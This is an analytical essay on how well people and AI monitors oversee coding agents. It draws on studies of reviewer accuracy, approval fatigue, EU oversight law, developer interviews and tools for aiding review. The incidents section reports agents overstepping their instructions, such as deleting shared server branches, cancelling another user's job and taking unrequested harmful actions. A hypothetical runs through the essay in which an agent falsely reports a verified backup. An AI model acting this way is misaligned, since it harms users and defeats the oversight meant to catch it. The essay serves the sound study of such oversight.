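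Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when their judgments were right.

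The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. If only 20 of 1,000 assertions were wrong, programmers rejecting at these rates would catch about 10 of them and also reject about 256 right ones.

Participants did worst on an assertion about a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each only once. Only 10% saw that the assertion was wrong, while 92% accepted the correct version. The faulty assertion is wrong when the first list contains a repeat. For example, the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 share only the number 1, but the assertion requires the result to be 1, 1. A programmer who tries two lists without repeats won't find the error, just as someone who tests the billing code with cancelled charges won't discover that it ignores refunds.

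The researchers then asked ten other people to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example where it failed. But in 14 of those 18, they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Working through an example was their most revealing test, but people seem to save it for assertions that already look doubtful, so they may never use it on one that looks right.

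AI-written explanations of the assertions didn't help overall, and those that left out one of the assertion's conditions were worse than exact ones. Participants who saw these incomplete explanations were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw none, although this difference could be chance. They were also more confident, averaging 4.25 out of 5 instead of 3.99. The interface that listed requirements also made people more confident without improving their judgements.

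In this study, a wrong assertion was one that rejected a correct result. Approving one would usually cause a false alarm later, and would do lasting damage only if someone changed working code to make it pass. The study therefore measures how well people judge assertions, but it doesn't measure how many silent defects would get past the assertions they approve.

Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions improved accuracy. This conflicts with the trend among Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers. The difference may be because those programmers had to repair the code as well as judge it, and repair depends more on skill. The trend is also based on only 13 people at the two extremes, so it may not hold in a larger study.

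### What short tasks can show about real work

Between half and two thirds of the functions, answers, plans and assertions that participants reviewed were faulty. The requests an engineer reviews are mostly sound, and because rare failures are easier to miss, she would probably catch a smaller share of them than these participants did. But participants had little to lose, and one programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort. The engineer also knows her own database, while the participants were reviewing unfamiliar code. Because some of these differences would lower her detection rate and others would raise it, the 39% can't be converted into a rate for her job.

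As with the simulator tests, comparisons within an experiment are more likely to apply to real reviews. Two of the experiments, which used different tasks and different programmers, found that participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. That shared finding is better evidence about real reviewers than any single detection rate.

The measured chain needs more care when applied to the engineer. Among programmers who checked a relevant risk, 88% obtained evidence that exposed the defect, but they had the requirements and the code on one screen and could run an example in seconds. The engineer has to know that a backup log exists, find it and have permission to open it, so her weakest step could be the third rather than the second, as it was for the programmers. A real change may also affect dozens of files, and Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex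 code to make people's judgements worse, though they did not test this.

The experiment did not test whether programmers notice an assumption that becomes false after approval, because everything they needed to know was already true when they reviewed the code. The programmers were also 35 or younger, and they reviewed code written for the experiment rather than changes to a system they had run for years. A more realistic test would give experienced engineers a long series of ordinary requests about their own systems, including a few planted failures whose evidence lay outside the agent's trace. It would count both the failures they caught and the sound requests they rejected.

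## How people approve agent actions in practice

Outside the laboratory, the EU's AI Act gives one of the clearest statements of what a reviewer should be able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or banks use to assess credit. In its current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

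1. understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this matches the steps of catching a failure, from obtaining evidence to acting on it. But the duty covers what the system must let overseers do, and Article 14 sets no detection rate. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Knowing about automation bias also seems to offer little protection. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

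When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the law also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because pairs of pilots who read the same false fire message did no better than pilots flying alone.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Most coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category even then, so the companies that use them largely decide for themselves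 what review involves.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned against expecting too much of reviewers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or misleading, each with an example. Some examples involve AI and others simpler programs.

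| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| It doesn't influence the person's judgement | Radiologists did worse when AI suggestions were wrong |
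| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's estimate of whether a suspect would reoffend |
| The person has the authority to disagree | An advisory group had no power over the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they knew little about |
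| The person has the means to override the system | Polish job advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines for overriding a program that sorted job seekers |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressants when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge cancer treatments that IBM's Watson recommended |
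| The person knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a score for the risk of domestic violence |
| The person is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian |
| The person's intentions fit the role | Australian welfare staff sent out debt notices without proper review, under pressure to process more of them |

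These are single cases, but the Polish and Australian ones show how an organisation can discourage its reviewers from looking for mistakes or prevent them from correcting any they find. Some local managers in Poland discouraged or banned overrides, so an adviser who spotted a mistake might have been unable to correct it. In Australia, managers prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, which gave staff a reason not to look for mistakes.

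The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making decisions by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A company that followed this advice would test its migration agent as thoroughly as if the engineer were not approving its actions.

### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The researchers wanted experienced, heavy users, who should know the agents' weaknesses better than most people, and 13 of the 17 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked on other teams at the researchers' own large technology company, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss their work.

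They did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. They planned with the agent and split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it and start again.

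How closely the developers reviewed the finished code depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was slow because the developers had not written the code themselves. Whenever the agent fixed one thing, they had to recheck the rest in case it had changed something else.

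Participants took four shortcuts to save effort. One was to judge the work by the agent's plan, which several participants did. One of them said, "I just look at the plan," and did not care what the agent did in between. This works only if the agent follows the plan, and another participant complained that agents sometimes "go on a tangent". Even an agent that follows its plan can do harm if the plan rests on a false assumption, as the engineer's migration plan does.

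Participants also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results are easier to review than code. Another thought nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. Somebody would then have to review the tests instead and notice what they left out. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

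Skimming was another way to cope with the volume of code. One developer glanced over the list of functions the agent had written and checked that its work matched the reasons it gave. This can catch an agent that says one thing and does another, but not a false assumption behind both the reasons and the work, because the two will agree. Another developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. The diagram made the change easier to understand, but it also came from the agent, so it could contain the same false assumptions as the code.

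Finally, developers trusted the agent where they lacked knowledge themselves. One, who had never used a particular software library, said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but may not have known enough to recognise an error. A third gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents that both failed to open the backup log could agree that the migration was safe.

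One researcher analysing the interviews at first saw these habits as risky shortcuts, while another saw them as ways of coping. They eventually agreed that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary, because nobody can check everything an agent does. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts cause people to miss an error. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may often be enough. One company's habits may also have shaped the findings, although the five developers from other companies described similar experiences.

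### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and interpreted it as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

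That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because most requests may deserve approval. The share of requests that a reviewer rejects depends on three things:

share rejected = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of sound requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who catches all 20 and wrongly rejects 10 sound requests approves 97% of requests, as does a reviewer who catches none and wrongly rejects 30.

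The approval rate sets an upper limit on detection. If 10% of requests were bad, a reviewer who rejected 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the bad ones. But nobody knows what share of Claude Code's requests are bad, so the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could be due to fewer bad requests or to less attention from users.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure attention directly. But it fits the interviews, in which developers described putting a lot of effort into the plan. It also suggests that the engineer would review a migration plan more carefully than a prompt to run one command, though she might still not check the backup.

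A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of system command. The approval rate doesn't include actions that went ahead without a prompt.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

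Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they oversee agents and have not necessarily stopped overseeing them. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting give this some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

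However, an interruption shows only that somebody noticed a problem or changed their mind, and the logs don't count unnoticed problems. The interviewed developers, who were experienced users too, said they rarely watched their agents. The trend may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions have presumably had good results.

Stepping in late is safe if the person can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from agents built by its customers were irreversible, so stepping in late should usually work. At that rate, though, an agent that took 1,000 actions would take about eight that nobody could reverse. Deleting the old database without a backup is one example, and the migration would look fine until it was too late to interrupt.

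### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic directly tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of decline approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also point out that an agent's user has to both get the task done and judge whether each step is safe. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them, so the late group may have been less careful from the start.

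A reviewer who caught bad requests at the overall rate would find about 3 of the 20 in the example and approve the other 17. If she still rejected 30 requests in total, about 27 of them would be sound. Her approval rate would be 97%, the same as if she had caught every bad request.

This detection rate is low, given that anyone could see the danger by reading the prompt. The engineer's failed backup would not even appear in her prompt. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default.

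### Twice the output, with a smaller share reviewed by people

Companies can also look for signs of failed review after the work is done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

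The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers can't be sure how much of the increase it caused. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up partly through more human review, but mainly by moving review to software.

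| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it later had about 310. The number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting as before.

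A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have checked it carefully and had nothing to add. When people did review AI-authored changes, they seem to have engaged with them. These changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more serious errors through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next week or two. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also gives some support to the view that companies can manage with human review of a smaller share of changes.

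Reverts are a crude measure, though, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change rather than patching it. Some faults will take longer to appear than the study lasted, and others make the code harder to maintain without breaking anything. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times on the same measure. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

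A large fall in detection could also have little effect on reverts. Suppose 2% of proposed changes contain a silent defect, and one in ten of the defects that reviewers miss leads to a revert. If the detection rate fell from 40% to 20%, the share of changes approved with a defect would rise from 1.2% to 1.6%. Reverts caused by those defects would rise only from 0.12% to 0.16% of changes, which would be hard to see among reverts for other reasons. The flat revert rate is therefore evidence against a disaster at this company, but it is weak evidence about whether reviewers were catching failed assumptions.

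### Incidents

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies can exist both on a developer's computer and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

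In another example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. OpenAI has also reported that some agents treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended.

Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone approved these actions, so they illustrate what a reviewer would have to catch but don't show that a reviewer missed it. The branch deletion would be easy to miss because the user had asked for a clean-up, and deleting old branches looks like part of that. A reviewer would have to notice that the command applied to the server and remember that other people might need the branches there.

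There is some evidence that harmful actions get through manual approval. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate across all sessions is probably much lower, because these sessions already looked suspicious. An AI model also did the grading, and some of the actions may have run without a prompt because the user had earlier clicked "don't ask again".

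Public records include clearer examples of people accepting false AI output, though not always from agents. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for incidents in which people relied on AI without checking it adequately. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI. They discuss, for example, a brief in which lawyers cited six court cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers had assumed the cases were real, and the mistake came to light after the other side's lawyers couldn't find them.

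## Tests of ways to help reviewers

Most aids for reviewers target one step in noticing a failed assumption. Programmers who missed silent defects most often erred in choosing what to check, so an aid that directs reviewers to the right assumption could probably help most. Other aids help reviewers weigh the evidence or see what an AI agent did. A company can also have another AI model or an automatic test do the check.

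Researchers have tested few of these aids on people who review AI agents. Many of the tests measured something other than the detection rate, such as how confident people were or how many doubts they raised.

### Finding the assumption

In the late 1980s, the US Army was planning decades ahead by extending current trends, which became a poor guide as the Cold War ended. The research institute RAND developed an alternative that starts from what a plan takes for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe it as mainly a tool for improving existing plans, which makes it suitable for reviewers. They call an assumption important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. The engineer could apply their five steps to her database migration like this:

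| Step | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Identify important assumptions | Last night's backup finished and will still exist when the migration starts |
| Identify what could make them fail | The disk fills up, or a clean-up job deletes the file |
| Define signposts, which warn that an assumption is becoming doubtful | Free disk space falls below the size of a backup |
| Define shaping actions, which protect the assumption | Exclude the backup from the clean-up job |
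| Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure | Keep the old database for a week after the switch |

The signposts remain useful after approval, when a one-off review can no longer help. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The case for the platform assumed that gas prices would not fall, which depended partly on an informal European agreement that limited the Soviet Union to 35% of the market. Better relations between the Soviet Union and NATO would therefore be an early sign that prices might fall.

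A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would remain the main keeper of global stability. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would be some evidence against the assumption, but even seven such cases in a row would not be conclusive. The engineer's signposts can be much clearer. She can read the amount of free disk space from the machine, whereas "backup verified" in an agent's report may be false.

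People also have to find assumptions that they no longer notice. RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to say what the Army should now do. Before answering, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Asking whether any country could still threaten the United States, for instance, shows that the Army's plans depend on the answer. In the same way, an engineer just back from a long holiday might ask whether the backups were still working. Dewar and colleagues found that identifying an organisation's assumptions required people who knew it well, but that outsiders were almost better at thinking of changes that could break those assumptions.

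RAND didn't compare plans made with and without the method. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that such a method works, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. The Army found it useful, but planners can find a list of assumptions useful even if it omits the one that later fails. The method also takes too long to use for every command an agent proposes. A team could instead work through it once for each common type of task and reuse the results.

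Gary Klein's premortem is much quicker. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed badly, and each writes down reasons why. This resembles the crystal-ball exercise for naval officers. The premortem also makes doubts easier to voice, because everyone has been told to find fault.

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The experiment counted the reasons but didn't test whether they were correct. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is flawed, but the main result doesn't show whether people found the real flaws. A reviewer who did a premortem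 for every request might also reject more requests that were sound.

Cohen and colleagues tested their critical-thinking training on 60 officers at one naval school and 35 at another. Trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with their assessment, offered more explanations for it and considered more alternatives. In at least one scenario, they also agreed more often with an expert's assessment. This is stronger evidence than the premortem has, because noticing conflicting evidence is part of detecting a false assumption. But agreement with an expert is only a rough measure of accuracy, and the officers were tested just after finishing the course.

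### Weighing the evidence

Before a transfusion, a hospital technologist has to work out which antibodies are in the patient's blood, because some could destroy the donor's red cells. She mixes the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells whose surface molecules are known. If a sample carries an antibody's target and doesn't react, she can usually rule out that antibody. This assumes the antibody is strong enough to cause a visible reaction.

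In the 1990s, a group at Ohio State University built a program to help with this work. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, a reissue of an early article) describes a pilot study of two versions of the program with 32 certified technologists. One version completed parts of the analysis on request. The other monitored the technologists' own analysis and pointed out mistakes. The version that completed parts of the analysis led to 29% more errors than the version that pointed out mistakes.

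*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) then compared the critic with no help at all. Across four cases, technologists who had the critic made fewer misdiagnoses than those who didn't. A difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

The most relevant case was one that the program's knowledge didn't fully cover. Technologists who used the critic still did better on it, but the researchers call this only a trend, so it could be chance. Even so, nothing suggests the critic caused the harm that the flight planner's early suggestion may have caused over Texas. One likely reason is that each technologist formed her own view of the evidence before the program commented. It interrupted her when its analysis differed from hers and never gave her a finished answer to accept.

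A critic of this kind saves little work, since the person still does the whole analysis and somebody has to write down the rules of the field in advance. A company uses an agent because it doesn't want the engineer to do the migration herself. But she could write a short list of what must be true before the agent deletes the old database, and a program could then criticise her list. If she left the backup off, the program might remind her. The blood-bank study makes this idea plausible but didn't test it.

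A simpler method is to make people decide before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

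Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* points out that people preferred the less demanding designs but performed worse with them. A company that chose its approval screen by asking reviewers which they liked would probably choose one with which they catch fewer errors.

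Participants could form their own opinions from the pictures. An engineer can't easily decide whether to approve a plan before she reads it, though she can write down her conditions for approving it. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of thinking first, but it doesn't show that a reviewer who did so would remember the backup.

In 2016, Joseph Mercado and his colleagues tested showing people more of the information behind a machine's recommendations. Thirty participants directed unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended the first, but the second was better in three of the eight missions. One display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also included the agent's predicted outcomes and its level of uncertainty.

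With more information, participants accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. By contrast, the interface that listed an AI agent's requirements and assumptions made reviewers more confident but didn't help them catch more errors. The difference may be partly because Mercado's participants had information that the agent had not taken into account, so they could tell what was missing from its reasoning when they saw it.

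They also had an alternative ready, so anyone who doubted the first plan could choose the second. An engineer who doubts her agent's plan has to work out another one or delay the migration. Displaying the agent's uncertainty would help her only if the agent is uncertain about the assumption that failed. An agent that takes a dated file as proof of a finished backup may report no uncertainty.

### Seeing what the agent did

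The agent in the spreadsheet study begins with an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it writes a formula or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user change only that step. Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, used this agent for one task and an ordinary agent for another.

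In the experiments on agent review, people found only slightly more problems when they used the step-by-step agent. That count includes problems the tool pointed out, and the researchers report no significance test. The study therefore gives little evidence that reviewing step by step helps people detect problems.

The step-by-step agent did improve participants' understanding. When asked what the agent had done and why, they gave an average of 4.38 relevant details after using the step-by-step agent and 2.94 after using the ordinary one. Several said the opening list drew their attention to discrepancies they would otherwise have missed, and one thought the result would have been zero without it.

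They also trusted the step-by-step agent more, though their results were no better. Because of that trust, one participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough." Only six of the 16 used the feature that displayed the formulas and their sources. The tasks lasted 15 minutes, but an agent that worked for a day might pause hundreds of times to explain its steps. People would probably read the last of those explanations carelessly, like the testers who rarely rejected a dangerous command late in a session.

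For long tasks, software could select what the user needs to see. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a program, described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, that collects the messages, commands, results and code from an agent's work and groups them by activity, with a link from each piece to its source. An AI monitor reads this grouped record and lists decisions that the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

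This could expose some false reports. The claim "backup verified" would appear beside the command it was based on, and the engineer could see that the command had only listed the contents of a folder. But the program can organise only what the agent recorded or produced. If nobody opened the backup log, the program won't show the error in it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on eight AI models. One test used 100 real coding sessions, most of which stopped just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made. In one session, a clean-up would have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to identify the decision without seeing the objection. The new format improved scores on this task for seven of the eight models, but none scored above 0.52 out of 1. It improved scores for finding the right evidence in all eight, by 0.03 to 0.12.

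Another test used 500 silent defects that the researchers had introduced. Each changed what a program did without making any of its existing tests fail. For instance, a program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the documentation required an exact match. The format usually helped the monitors here too. No human reviewers took part in these comparisons, so they don't show whether people would catch more with such reports. The monitors' scores suggest that a reviewer who relied on their lists would often miss the decision that mattered.

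### Asking another model to review

If people miss so much, a company might let a second AI do the review. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models as code reviewers. The code was the same ten models' earlier work on real open-source projects, and hidden tests showed which pieces were wrong. The study paired each of 1,090 wrong pieces with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 pieces without knowing which model had written them.

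The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

A reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad is the difference between two shares:

discrimination = share of wrong work rejected − share of correct work rejected

The share of bad requests rejected minus the share of sound requests rejected is zero, on average, for a reviewer who rejects at random, however often she does it. It was at most 0.15 for any of the ten models. In the earlier batch of 1,000 requests, 20 of which were bad, a strict model that rejected 41% of sound requests would reject about 402 of the 980 sound ones and catch at most 11 of the bad ones. A lenient model that caught 23% of the bad requests would find about 5 and still reject at least 78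 sound ones.

By the same measure, the programmers who judged AI-written assertions scored 0.23, slightly better than the models. This doesn't show that people are better at reviewing the same work, because the programmers judged single lines about short functions, while the models judged changes to whole projects.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) report much better results for AI supervisors. Small models worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, recalled products and recorded damaged stock. Before each action that the small model couldn't undo, an AI supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action with another. The supervisor could do this once per run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail.

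To measure the effect, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They let the worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The gain in the table is the difference in success rate between the two sets of runs.

| Supervisor | Stepped in, of 62 failing runs | Stepped in, of 25 sound runs | Gain on failing runs |
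|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 points |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run and few of the sound ones. But they could step in at an average of 17 points per run, so a high count in the first column doesn't mean that the supervisor found the actual mistake. The gains are a stricter measure, and they show that more than half of the failing runs stayed unrepaired.

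When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, 14.5 more than its live corrections. In the live test, it tended to step in early and make the worker read a document or an order, after which the worker could still make the same mistake. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them. A company that chose a live supervisor because it explained past incidents well could therefore choose badly.

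Many of the failures involved an unchecked assumption. For example, some boxes carried an old printed batch number, and the correct one was in a QR code. In 17 of the 33 failures that involved images, the worker had never opened an attachment. When models diagnosed these runs afterwards, their corrections gained 50.2 points, compared with 27.6 when the worker had looked at the images. Often the correction only had to make the worker look. The engineer also needs to be made to look, because she would see what is wrong as soon as she opened the backup log.

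Several differences could explain why these supervisors did so much better than the code reviewers. The workers were mostly weak models that made the same mistakes repeatedly, and the researchers had selected runs that failed reliably. The code reviewers had to judge strong models' work that had been submitted as finished. The supervisors could also compare a specific action, such as a refund of €26.55, with the shop's written policy. Review by a second model is therefore most promising where the rules are explicit and the model can access the relevant records.

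The two best supervisors also required more computing. They wrote about 59,000 and 79,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, while the others wrote between 9,000 and 19,000. At the false-alarm rates in the table, a supervisor would also interrupt between 39 and 314 of the 980 sound requests in the earlier example, though 25 sound runs are too few to estimate this well.

### Running a check from outside

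Cuadron and Gupta also tested what happens when an agent gets outside feedback that its work is wrong. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting with the code left by the previous requests. Hidden tests, drawn from those the projects' developers had written, checked each result, but the agent never received the test results.

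Agents completed about 95% of requests when they started from correct code, but only 51% of 20-request chains ended with every hidden test passing. Much of that drop is expected because failures accumulate over a chain. If each request independently had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Chains did better than that partly because agents sometimes accidentally fixed an earlier mistake.

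A better comparison isolates the effect of an unnoticed mistake by giving agents the same requests on different code. They failed 9–19 percentage points more often on code that contained such a mistake than on the developers' own code. It made little difference whether a person or an agent had written the earlier code, as long as it had passed the tests. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake, so another check was needed.

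In the next experiment, an agent that failed a request received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from the message. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

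The repairs raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3–9 percentage points, and they required between 47 and 294 extra calls to the model per chain. More than a quarter of chains still failed even with the best model. Telling the agent once which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of telling it only that something was wrong.

Mistaken warnings did little damage. The researchers sometimes told two of the models that correct work had failed, and the work was still correct after about 98% of the resulting repairs. With mistaken warnings on one correct submission in ten, the share of chains the models completed fell by at most 2 percentage points. False alarms are therefore more acceptable from a check that triggers another look than from one that stops the work, such as an engineer's refusal to approve a migration.

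The hidden tests detected every failure, by the benchmark's standard, and reviewers usually don't. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that a user can often tell that something is wrong by trying the result. Trying the result works for a page that won't load but much less well for a silent defect, which programmers often missed even though they could run the code. The agents made their eight-point gain with reliable verdicts, so the gain would probably be smaller if a person judged the work by eye.

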